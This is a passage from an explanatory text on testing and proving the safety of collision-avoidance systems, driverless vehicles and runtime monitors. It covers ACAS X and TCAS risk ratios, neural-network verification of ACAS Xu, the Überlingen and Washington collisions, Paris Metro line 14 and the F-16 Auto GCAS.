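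*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) scores the opponent first on causing a failure and then on how likely that failure is. A run that ends without a failure loses more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed, so the score improves as the opponent gets closer to causing one. Each disturbance also adds the logarithm of its probability, which is more negative for rarer events. Two one-in-ten disturbances together lower the score by 4.6 points, while a single one-in-a-thousand disturbance lowers it by 6.9, so the pair scores better. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the best score is the most likely one the search has found.

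Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X this way for its developers. They took 100 starting positions from the encounter model and let the opponent try up to 2,000 times from each. It produced a near mid-air collision from 18 of the 100 positions. In a separate comparison, plain simulation with the same computing time produced no near mid-air collisions.

In one failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found failures from 25 of 100 starting positions. Some of these failures came from a coordination fault in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the system gave them all the same climb rate to follow. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

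The 18% is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails, because the opponent was trying to make it fail and the starting positions were already dangerous. The probability of the most likely failure can also be far lower than the total probability of failure. If one sequence of events leading to failure has a probability of one in a billion, and a million others each have a probability of one in a trillion, the others together are a thousand times more likely than the first. Fixing only the first would remove about 0.1% of the total probability of failure.

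Corso and colleagues separate three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. A developer can repair a system after finding a failure, but a regulator needs the probability to compare with a tolerable rate. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that speeding up the search can make the probabilities misleading. Engineers can use the failures from a search to choose a better sampling distribution, but they still have to weight the results. If a search finds no failure, one may still exist, and only a proof covering every case could rule it out.

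### How much TCAS and ACAS X reduce the risk

Regulators evaluate collision avoidance systems by the risk ratio, which is the risk of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the risk without it. A ratio of 10% means the system reduces near mid-air collisions by 90%, after accounting for any it causes. A ratio above 100% would mean it causes more than it prevents.

The estimates that TCAS cuts the risk about 8-fold or 62-fold come from *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009). The study drew 500,000 encounters from the American encounter model and simulated them with the existing version of TCAS, 7.0, and a proposed replacement, 7.1.

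| Equipment and response | Risk ratio, version 7.0 | Risk ratio, version 7.1 | Reduction in risk, version 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.45% | 12.29% | 8-fold |
| Both have it, but one does not respond | 9.85% | 9.61% | 10-fold |
| Both have it and respond | 1.61% | 1.59% | 62-fold |

The 62-fold figure depends heavily on both pilots following the TCAS instructions. If one ignores them, most of the benefit of the second TCAS unit disappears. The Dutch study of pilot responses showed that real pilots ignore them fairly often, so the reduction in real flights is probably well below 62-fold even when both aircraft have TCAS.

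Espindle and colleagues used importance sampling because these failures are rare even in simulated encounters. About three encounters in 1,000 ended in a near mid-air collision without TCAS, compared with about one in 21,000 with TCAS on both aircraft. So 500,000 ordinary runs with TCAS on both aircraft would have contained only 24 near mid-air collisions, and the estimated rate would typically have been off by 20%. That would be enough to show that TCAS helps a great deal, but not to compare a ratio of 1.61% with one of 1.59%. Testing both versions on the same encounters also helps, because much of the chance variation cancels out.

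The ratio is based on near mid-air collisions, and Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten of these are actual collisions. The ratio therefore also applies to actual collisions only if that fraction is about the same with TCAS as without it.

The developers of ACAS X also used simulation to design the system. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning, in which the developers simulated the system, looked at the results, changed the logic by hand or with an automatic optimiser, and simulated it again. They had to balance the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, which become more frequent when the system warns earlier and may lead pilots to stop trusting it. Every change meant repeating the simulations. Engineers can run fewer of them by using a surrogate model, a quick approximation that predicts how a change will affect the results, and saving the full simulation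 for promising designs.

Lee and colleagues report that a later version led to fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. In a set of 75 million encounters, the probability of one fell from 4.4 to 3.6 in 10,000, a reduction of 17%. In another set, focused on a known weakness in how TCAS reverses its instructions, it fell by 54%. In a third set, the number of alerts fell by about half. Using several sets matters after so much tuning, because a system can become good at the particular encounters its designers use to adjust it.

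### Finding failures in a driverless truck

Researchers were applying the cross-entropy method to driverless vehicles by 2016. But according to Warner and colleagues, most demonstrations of such methods used simple academic driving programs, which fail much more often than commercial ones. In a project between Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics, they tried two methods on the planning software of a commercial driverless truck.

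In the test, another vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway while the simulator added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple driving program collided in 40% of ordinary random runs. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, so the 3/r rule gives a confidence bound of 0.15% per run.

After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. But these collisions were very similar to one another and required much less likely errors than the collisions found by the other method, diffusion-based failure sampling. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a program to generate sequences of errors, keeps the most dangerous 30%, and retrains the program on those. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the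 collision. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

These results give the truck's developers failures to study that 2,000 ordinary runs did not reveal. Neither percentage is a failure probability, and the study did not estimate one, so the results do not show how often the truck would collide on a highway. The study also covered only one manoeuvre.

Warner and colleagues assumed a normal distribution for the sensor errors, with a spread that grows with distance, rather than measuring a real sensor. They treated this distribution as a limit that the truck's sensors should meet, and argue that a sensor within the limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That is reasonable if real errors have the same form and are smaller. But a limit on the typical size of an error does not rule out a sensor that places a vehicle slightly too far away for several seconds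 in a row, or fails to detect it at all.

### The estimate still depends on the model

Every weight in importance sampling depends on a probability from the model. In the example with two kinds of dangerous encounter, suppose the model assumes that late turns happen once in 10,000 encounters, but they actually happen once in 1,000. The estimate for late turns is then ten times too low, but its calculated error stays the same because it measures only random variation in the sampling.

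Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution. The failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in the cross-entropy example depends on the sensor's errors following a normal curve out to six standard deviations. If a loose connector makes one reading in ten million far too high, the true probability is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the estimate. To rule out a fault that frequent with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30 million real readings with no such error.

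*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich and Krasowski, 2026) proposes an estimator whose error can be bounded after a limited number of runs. With a stated confidence, the estimate is within a stated margin of the failure probability. This guarantee limits sampling error, but it applies to the failure probability under the model, so it does not cover errors in the model.

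Even in aviation, estimates of how much TCAS reduces risk can vary considerably with the choice of encounter model. Espindle and colleagues found lower risk ratios with the American model than with the European one. TCAS works less well when aircraft are climbing or descending, and 60% to 75% of aircraft in the American model were in level flight during an encounter, compared with 35% to 55% in the European model. A European regulator should therefore not assume that TCAS also reduces risk 62-fold in Europe.

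## Proving safety within a model

Unlike a simulation, a proof covers every encounter the model allows. If the model allows sudden climbs, engineers can't complete a proof of safety without accounting for them, even if no one thought of them beforehand.

### What a proof needs

To prove that a system is safe, engineers need a precise safety property, a mathematical description of the system, and a description of everything the environment may do. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the example of a car with adaptive cruise control. The car follows another in a single lane, and the property is that the gap between them never reaches zero. The system consists of the controller and the car's equations of motion. The environment is the car in front, which drives at a constant speed.

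Suppose the following car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and is approaching the other at v metres per second. If it brakes now, the gap shrinks by another v²/10 metres, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The car can therefore still avoid a collision as long as:

gap > v²/10

Suppose the controller makes a decision once a second and puts off braking only if this condition will still be true a second later. With a gap of 70 metres and an approach speed of 20 metres per second, it may wait, because 50 metres will remain. At 50 metres it has to brake, because waiting would leave only 30. Braking also preserves the condition. So if the condition is true at the start, it stays true after every decision, and the cars never collide, however long the journey lasts. Mathematicians call such a condition an invariant.

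This argument covers infinitely many combinations of gap and speed, which no finite number of simulations could do, but it does not cover cases where the car in front brakes.

A simulator of the same road would need probabilities, such as how often the car in front slows down and by how much, whereas a proof needs limits. "Pilots usually react after about five seconds" is useful in a simulator, but a proof requires something like "pilots always react within five seconds". A proof establishes that a failure cannot happen under the stated conditions, rather than just estimating how often it happens, as a simulation does. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues write that formal methods provide guarantees because they cover all possible outcomes, but only "under a set of assumptions".

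An accepted simulator makes a proof easier to write and to believe. Experts have already agreed on the few quantities that describe an encounter between aircraft and on the equations for their motion. Engineers can keep both and replace the probabilities with limits. For example, the encounter model randomly samples a change in climb rate each second, while the model for the proof can allow any vertical acceleration up to a third of gravity. Collision avoidance also has an unusually clear property to prove, namely that the aircraft never have a near mid-air collision.

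### The ACAS X proof

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the system's developers to analyse the version for airliners. No system can always prevent a near mid-air collision, because two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. The researchers therefore worked out a "safe region" for each instruction, which is the set of situations in which following that instruction is certain to keep the aircraft apart. They proved that these regions were correct and then compared them with the table of scores that ACAS X uses to choose its instructions.

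Take the instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared, and then climbs at 25 feet per second or faster. An aircraft that starts in level flight takes 3.1 seconds to reach this rate. From then on, its gain in height after t seconds is at least:

25t − 39 feet

Suppose another aircraft approaches in level flight at the same altitude. The climbing aircraft has to be more than 100 feet above it by the time they are 500 feet apart horizontally. Climbing 100 feet takes 5.6 seconds, so at a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, the instruction is safe only if the aircraft are at least 1.7 miles apart when the pilot receives it.

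This calculation assumes that the pilot reacts at once. Jeannin and colleagues also allowed for a delay, during which, in the worst case, the pilot accelerates downwards at a third of gravity. After a three-second delay, the aircraft could be descending at 32 feet per second. It would then need about 17 seconds in total, instead of 5.6, to get 100 feet above its original altitude, and the safe distance would grow to almost five miles.

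The researchers described each safe region in two ways. One description refers to every moment of the flight, which suits a proof. The other consists of formulas that a computer can evaluate for a given situation with simple arithmetic. They used KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions, to prove that the two descriptions are equivalent. They also proved that no near mid-air collision can happen during any sequence of instructions if each one is safe, in this sense, when the system issues it. Because the formulas use symbols for quantities such as the delay, the proof also holds for other values, and the developers can change the table without repeating it.

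The comparison covered a table of 648,591,384,375 points, one for each combination of 187 directions and 37 speeds of relative horizontal motion, 101 horizontal distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 differences in altitude, and 33 states that record the previous instruction and whether the pilot seems to be following it. Following every possible flight from every point would have been infeasible, but the formulas reduced the work at each point to a little arithmetic.

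With a three-second delay, at 97.7% of the points either the table's instruction was provably safe or no instruction was. The remaining 2.3%, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's instruction was not provably safe but another was. With no delay, 2.4% of the points were counterexamples.

The 2.3% is a share of the points, not a failure rate. Every point counts equally, however rarely aircraft get into that situation, and the designers had placed some of the points closer together where the danger was greater. The 97.7% includes the hopeless cases, so it doesn't measure how often ACAS X is safe.

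In one counterexample, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If neither had changed course, the first would have passed about 1,000 feet above the second. The table's instruction was "do not climb", so the first aircraft would have levelled off, and the second would have come down to within 67 feet of its altitude about 20 seconds later. The developers traced the problem mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and began to improve that part of the system.

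Many other counterexamples may have been harmless, because the researchers rejected any instruction that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X can change its instruction as an encounter develops. They also checked only the points stored in the table. Real aircraft are nearly always between these points, where ACAS X blends the surrounding scores. The instruction with the best blended score may not be the best choice at any of those points, so the comparison did not establish that ACAS X is safe between them.

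### What the assumptions exclude

Each assumption made the mathematics manageable by leaving something out:

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed | An aircraft that turns, levels off or follows its own collision-avoidance system |
| The pilot's own aircraft changes only its vertical motion | A pilot who turns or slows down as well |
| The system knows all positions and speeds exactly | Altimeter errors, noisy measurements and lost signals |
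| The pilot begins to comply within five seconds, or three for a strengthened instruction | A pilot who is slow, refuses or does the opposite |
| Only one other aircraft is nearby | Encounters with two or more |
| The table alone determines the instruction | Adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground |

Jeannin and colleagues defend the first assumption by pointing out that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. A system should work in these simple encounters, but aircraft about to collide are not typical, and one of the pilots may well have started to turn.

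In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed this restriction by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. In some versions the other aircraft may change its vertical speed at any time, and in another it may change its horizontal direction. They proved that an aircraft starting in one of their safe regions always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near mid-air collision, even if the other pilot makes the worst possible choices.

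The other aircraft must still have limits, because if it could out-climb and out-dive the aircraft trying to avoid it, it could force a collision. The result also shows only that a safe manoeuvre exists. To find out whether ACAS X would choose it, engineers would have to compare these new regions with the table as well.

### Checking one answer from a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, can instruct an aircraft to turn left or right. An early table for these instructions took up more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns that it would not fit on certified aircraft equipment. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes.

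A neural network calculates its answer through layers of simple units. In these networks, each unit adds up weighted numbers from the layer before and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Each network has 300 such units. It takes five measurements, such as the distance between the aircraft and their speeds, and scores five instructions: a strong or weak turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary.

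Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (*Reluplex*, 2017) considered this insufficient, because a network's inputs are continuous and it may give a wrong answer between two that testers have tried. They wanted to prove properties for all inputs in a range at once. This is hard because each unit either passes on its total or outputs zero, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. If every unit always passed on its total, the network would be a set of linear equations and the proof would be easy.

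Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of these combinations. It searches for an input that would violate the property, and if none exists, the property holds throughout the range. During the search, it lets some units temporarily break their own rule and then repairs them. It splits a unit into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing, and splitting about 10% of the units was often enough.

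The researchers checked ten properties. One was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. They proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of computing. For another property, the program found an input for which a network's output differed from the original table, and the team planned to retrain that network. A third property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable, so the requirement had been too strict. The program used ordinary rounded arithmetic, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that this fell short of a full guarantee. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

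All of these properties are "open-loop", meaning they concern a single output for a single set of measurements. They do not establish that the aircraft stay apart. Suppose a network alternated each second between left-turn and right-turn instructions. It would pass the first of these checks at every moment, because its output would never be "clear of conflict", while the aircraft flew almost straight into the other one. Ruling this out requires a "closed-loop" analysis, which includes how the aircraft moves after each instruction, the new measurements that result, and the network's next output.

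### Checking the whole flight

*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, reports such an analysis for ten scenarios with both aircraft at the same altitude. The researchers started from a block of possible positions, for example one 10,000 feet long and 400 feet wide, and calculated everywhere the aircraft could go from there. All ten scenarios were safe. They were not meant to cover every situation, and the situations left out turned out to matter.

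Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to cover the full range of speeds and directions. They assumed that the system's sensors were perfect, that the aircraft obeyed each instruction immediately, and that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. These assumptions favoured the system, and a safe one should at least cope under them.

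They worked backwards from every possible near mid-air collision. They calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the instruction that led to the collision, and then repeated the step from those positions. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. If a path led back to the limit of the system's range, about 11.5 miles, then an aircraft could start there, obey every instruction, and still have a near mid-air collision.

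Bak and Tran found such paths within a minute. They then ran the original networks, without the rounding, from the same starting positions, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case an aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft trying to avoid a fast one. The researchers proved the rounded system safe when the avoiding aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 mph), which is faster than most drones can fly. They found another failure just below that range, at 964 feet per second. The proof applies only to the version with rounding. A manufacturer could install that version in the aircraft, but it would probably perform slightly worse.

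Bak and Tran also tried random simulation. In 150 million runs with both aircraft at the same altitude, about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a near mid-air collision, so simulation did reveal a problem. But the avoiding aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in these failures, whereas the backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second. An engineer who had only the simulations might have restricted the system to aircraft flying faster than 500 feet per second and believed this solved the problem.

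These networks were an early prototype, and the simulations spread starting speeds and directions evenly instead of using realistic frequencies, so the results do not give a collision rate for any aircraft in service.

### Guarantees without a time limit

Closed-loop tools usually calculate a system's behaviour for a fixed time ahead, often only seconds. That may be enough for one encounter between aircraft, but cruise control has to be safe on a journey of any length. Teuber and colleagues solve this with an invariant like the one for the two cars.

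Their method starts from a proof that any controller that follows certain rules is safe. For the cars, the rule is to choose only accelerations that preserve the invariant. The researchers then check that the network's answer obeys the rules for every input that satisfies the invariant. If it does, the invariant still holds after each answer, so the system stays safe indefinitely. Like Katz, Barrett and colleagues, they only have to check single answers, but they take the property they check from a proof about the whole system rather than from someone's judgement of what a good answer is.

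For aircraft, they took the rules from the ACAS X proof of Jeannin and colleagues. They examined eight networks that give vertical instructions, one for each possible previous instruction, and assumed that the other aircraft was in level flight. The networks for use after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were not, and for each the program listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of inputs that could lead to a near mid-air collision. In one example, a network changed the instruction from a climb at 1,500 feet per minute to a descent at the same rate, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

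Even the two positive results are narrow. They exclude the answer "clear of conflict" and depend on the assumptions of the original proof. When the researchers let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found failures in these two networks too.

### Where the tools stop

The aircraft examples involve fairly simple motion. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried a harder case, a drone a few centimetres across, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, that could drift on the wind and measure pollution. A neural network steers the drone by shifting its centre of mass. The researchers wanted to prove that, from any starting state, the drone would eventually settle close to a sloping line and stay there for the rest of the flight.

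They could not state this property in either of their two tools. Marabou analyses neural networks but cannot handle the differential equations that describe the drone's flight. CORA can handle these equations, but only over a limited time span. They therefore split the problem and proved a weaker property with each tool.

They used Marabou to check whether the network would steer the drone back towards the line when it was too far above or below. The proofs succeeded only when the drone was at least 13 times as far from the line as the distance they accepted in the CORA analysis. They described the resulting region around the line as "so wide as to be useless in real applications".

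With CORA, the calculated set of possible positions tended to grow until the program crashed. The researchers had to simplify the equations, divide the starting positions into small groups, and advance in steps of a hundredth of a second. Some calculations took more than eight hours. They eventually showed that one version of the network would bring the drone close enough to the line after 20 seconds. This proof allowed for uncertainty in the drone's starting height but assumed exact values for the other five quantities.

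The difficulty in CORA came from the equations for the airflow around the drone, not from the network, which had only 11 hidden units, compared with 300 in each ACAS Xu network. The equations were an obstacle even though the model had only two dimensions and no turbulence. A proof therefore needs a model that is simple as well as accurate, and for many systems no such model exists. Engineers can simplify the equations until the tools work, but they then have to show that the simplified model behaves like the real drone.

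### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 were approaching each other at right angles over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. An air traffic controller's lapse had allowed the conflict to develop, but both aircraft had TCAS, and the two units issued coordinated instructions for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

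But the controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. One of them remarked that TCAS was telling them to climb, but they continued down. The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS and descended as well. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet near the town of Überlingen. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), records that all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

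A proof like the one for ACAS X would not have covered this encounter. It assumes that pilots begin complying within seconds, but the Tupolev's crew did the opposite of their TCAS instruction. Applied to the Boeing, it also assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, which the Tupolev did not do. The game model of Cleaveland and colleagues allows the other aircraft to descend too, so it comes closer to what the Boeing faced. But a proof in that model would have helped only if the Boeing's system had chosen the manoeuvre that still worked.

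The designers' assumption about pilots had weak support at the time. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, investigators found the international rules on responding to TCAS instructions ambiguous, and national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The rule that TCAS takes priority over controllers makes the assumption more reasonable today, but does not guarantee that it holds on every flight.

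### What a proof is worth

Smith's argument about the early-warning station that mistook the moon for missiles applies to all of these proofs. Someone who used to doubt whether a collision-avoidance system was safe can now doubt the model's assumptions instead, such as that pilots react within five seconds or that other aircraft fly straight.

Suppose engineers have proved that a system never fails when all of their assumptions hold. Then:

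probability of failure ≤ probability that at least one assumption is false

Pilots near large American airports followed only 62% of first TCAS instructions, so a proof that assumes they obey cannot by itself rule out a failure in the other 38% of those encounters. The actual failure rate is far lower, because most encounters end harmlessly even when pilots ignore the instruction, but the evidence for that comes from simulation and experience rather than the proof. To support a claim of one failure in a billion encounters with the proof alone, engineers would have to show that every assumption holds in all but one encounter in a billion. By the 3/r rule, that would take three billion encounters without an exception, as many as they would need to test the system directly.

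Defenders of proof can answer that simulations also depend on assumptions, which are easier to overlook. A simulator produces results even if nobody has written down how quickly its pilots react, whereas a program such as KeYmaera accepts a proof only if the researchers have stated every assumption it needs. People can then take responsibility for each one. Regulators can tell pilots which instruction to obey, equipment standards can limit sensor errors, and the system itself can check some of the assumptions during flight.

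This is an advantage, but only for the assumptions that the mathematics needs. If a model contains only two aircraft, a theorem prover will not prompt its users to consider a third.

A better reason to attempt a proof is that doing so reveals faults. The comparison with the ACAS X table exposed the poor timing estimates while the developers could still correct them. Bak and Tran found failures at speeds where 150 million random simulations had found none. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship through changing winds, and it performed very well on average. They discovered only through verification that it was provably unsafe in a large part of its range, because certain unlikely winds could make it fail.

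How well such results carry over to the real world depends on whether the model's assumptions make the task easier or harder than it really is. The ACAS Xu prototype failed even with perfect sensors and another aircraft that flew straight. Real conditions are harder, so its developers could not blame the failures on an unrealistic model. If it had passed, the proof would have been weak evidence of safety for the same reason. Jeannin and colleagues instead assumed that the pilot could make the worst possible move during the delay. A real pilot is likely to do better than their proof requires, but some of their counterexamples may never occur. A regulator reading a proof should therefore look first for assumptions that make the system's task easier than it will be in service.

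These assumptions can be hard to choose for a driverless car. If pedestrians in the model can do anything, one of them can always step in front of a moving car, so only a parked car can be proved safe. If the model limits how suddenly pedestrians can move, the proof may succeed, but someone then has to show that real pedestrians stay within that limit, even though, unlike pilots, they have no training or rules of the air to make them do so.

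## Keeping a system within the conditions its model covers

If nobody can show that pedestrians will behave as a model assumes, engineers can sometimes keep pedestrians away from the system. They can also confine the system to situations the model describes well. Another option is to add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system or its surroundings during operation and can switch to a safe fallback. With any of these measures, the model no longer has to describe everything that might happen.

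### Paris Metro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Metro has run without drivers since October 1998. A wall separates each platform from the track, and its doors should open only when a train is standing behind them. People can't easily get in front of a train, so the designers did not have to predict how people would behave on the track. They mainly needed to know where the other trains were, how the track sloped and how well a train could brake.

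In this simplified world, engineers could prove the safety-critical software correct. They used the B method, which involves writing a mathematical specification and turning it into a program step by step, proving that each step agrees with the one before. According to *Safe and Reliable Metro Platform Screen Doors* (2023), they wrote over 110,000 lines of mathematical models, which produced 86,000 lines of program code. Nobody found a bug after the proofs, in testing or in service. The proofs did not show that the brakes worked, that the sensors reported the right positions, or that the specification was complete.

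CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) credits the method with more than 25 years of reliability. CLEARSY develops the proof tool, so it has a reason to praise the method, and the record is also weak evidence. A line that runs 20 hours a day operates for about 180,000 hours in 25 years. By the 3/r rule, dangerous failures could still happen as often as once in 60,000 hours. Counting 20 trains separately would lower that bound to once in 1.2 million hours. European railway rules allow only one failure in a billion hours when a failure could kill many people, so the rest of the evidence has to come from the proofs and the wall.

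The wall also creates a danger, because passengers could fall onto the track if its doors opened with no train there. The designers of one platform-door controller therefore proved a model of it correct as well, but the proof holds only while no component fails, so they still needed separate evidence about how often a sensor or relay breaks.

A mine or a port can keep people away from driverless trucks, but a city cannot wall off its streets. Freeways are somewhere in between. They are easier to model than city streets because they have no crossings and normally no pedestrians. But roadworks can put people and unfamiliar obstacles on a freeway overnight, and Waymo's cars got into trouble at a roadworks closure.

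### Detecting the limits

Restricting a system's operating conditions is cheaper than rebuilding its surroundings, but the system then has to detect when it is about to leave those conditions. This is easy for a line on a map or an altitude limit, but much harder for a limit like "no deep water on the road", because the car has to estimate the depth from camera images or other sensor data. In the April 2026 flood incident, Waymo's car detected possibly impassable water but drove on.

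Even a detector that rarely fails may not make a system safe enough. Suppose a driverless car meets deep water once in 10,000 hours, fails to recognise it one time in 100, and kills someone in one in ten of those cases. Floods alone would then cause one death in ten million hours, which is the European Commission's suggested limit for all causes combined. The car also has to detect the water early enough to stop before reaching it. A maker can reduce the danger without relying on the car's sensors by keeping cars off the roads when heavy rain is forecast.

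### The Washington collision

TCAS detects one of its limits reliably. When a descending aircraft's radar altimeter shows less than 900 feet above the ground, TCAS stops giving instructions to climb or descend and only warns of nearby traffic. The collision over Washington in January 2025 happened below this limit.

According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US accident investigators, TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" to the jet's crew about 20 seconds before the collision. The airline's rules forbade pilots to manoeuvre on such a warning alone, and the crew were busy with a turning approach at night. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact. Above the limit, TCAS would have issued instructions for avoiding the helicopter, and the crew had been trained to obey such instructions immediately.

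The designers had set the limit to prevent false alarms, because aircraft waiting on the ground to take off used to trigger instructions in landing aircraft. Newer transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, which removes much of this problem, but nobody lowered the limit. When investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the limit, only one could state the altitude that applied, according to an NTSB presentation (2026).

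Below 900 feet, preventing a collision depended on route design, controllers, and pilots seeing other aircraft. A helicopter following its route at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a jet approaching the runway, less than the 100 feet of vertical separation used to define a near mid-air collision. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two of the city's routes came within 500 feet of aeroplanes 348 times. The investigators named the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review the route among the causes.

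Waymo tried to keep its cars away from flooded roads, whereas the TCAS limit only switched off part of the protection in low airspace, which every aircraft still has to descend through to land. A restriction like the TCAS limit is acceptable only if something else protects people outside the limit, and someone has to check that it does.

The investigators also simulated the accident with the newer ACAS Xa. With its existing limits, ACAS Xa would have warned the crew about eight seconds earlier but still given no instruction. When the investigators allowed instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. That result covers one accident and does not show how many unnecessary instructions a lower limit would cause at other airports, so they asked the FAA to study whether a lower limit would be safe before requiring it.

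### Taking over in time

A runtime monitor allows engineers to use a complex controller they cannot prove safe, such as a neural network. In a self-driving car, for example, the complex controller normally drives, but the monitor can switch to a much simpler controller that only stops the car. Engineers call this runtime assurance, or the Simplex architecture. They have to prove that the simple controller works whenever the monitor switches to it, and that the monitor always switches in time. They can then update the complex controller without repeating the proof.

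The timing takes some care. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the monitor checks it every half second. Before the next check, the complex controller might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The car would then travel 7.75 metres and reach 16 metres per second. If the brakes take a quarter of a second to respond, it would travel another 4 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it would need 21.3 metres more to stop:

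7.75 + 4 + 21.3 ≈ 33.1 metres

The monitor must therefore take over now if the obstacle is less than 33.1 metres away. Waiting until the obstacle is within the car's present stopping distance of 22.5 metres could be too late. With a gap of 23 metres, a monitor that waited would leave the complex controller in charge for another half second. The car could then be 15.25 metres from the obstacle at the higher speed, and it would hit it at 11 metres per second, or about 25 mph.

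The calculation also depends on the road. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the monitor must take over at 54 metres. If the monitor always uses this distance, it will often take over unnecessarily on a dry road.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A system can also check the assumptions of its own safety proof. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, turns a proved model into formulas that a computer can evaluate during operation. One kind of formula checks the controller's decisions. Teuber and colleagues give a cruise-control example in which this formula always allows full braking, but allows other accelerations only if the gap and speed satisfy the conditions in the proof. They used the formula to check a neural network for all inputs in advance. A car could instead check each decision as the network makes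 it, and brake if the formula rejects one.

ModelPlex can also produce a formula that compares the observed motion with the motion the model allows. Suppose the model assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed of 15 metres per second. The car behind is 50 metres back and travelling at 25 metres per second. After one second, the gap should be 40 metres. If the sensors measure 38 metres, the car in front has probably braked, and the proof no longer applies.

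Noticing this doesn't make the car safe. The car in front has been braking at 4 metres per second squared and will stop after another 15 metres, so the car behind has 53 metres to stop. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 62.5 metres, and the cars collide. It would have stopped with more than 15 metres to spare if it had started braking when the car in front did. The model therefore needs enough margin for the system to survive until the monitor has noticed a false assumption.

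Measurement errors make this harder. If the sensors are often wrong by a metre, the monitor must tolerate differences of at least that size or it will keep raising false alarms. The more it tolerates, the later it detects that the car in front is braking.

### Monitors on the F-16

The best-known runtime monitor in service is Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Weber (2024), reporting for the US Air Force Research Laboratory in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Pilots may be unconscious from the forces of a tight turn or looking at something else. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. At the last moment before a predicted crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

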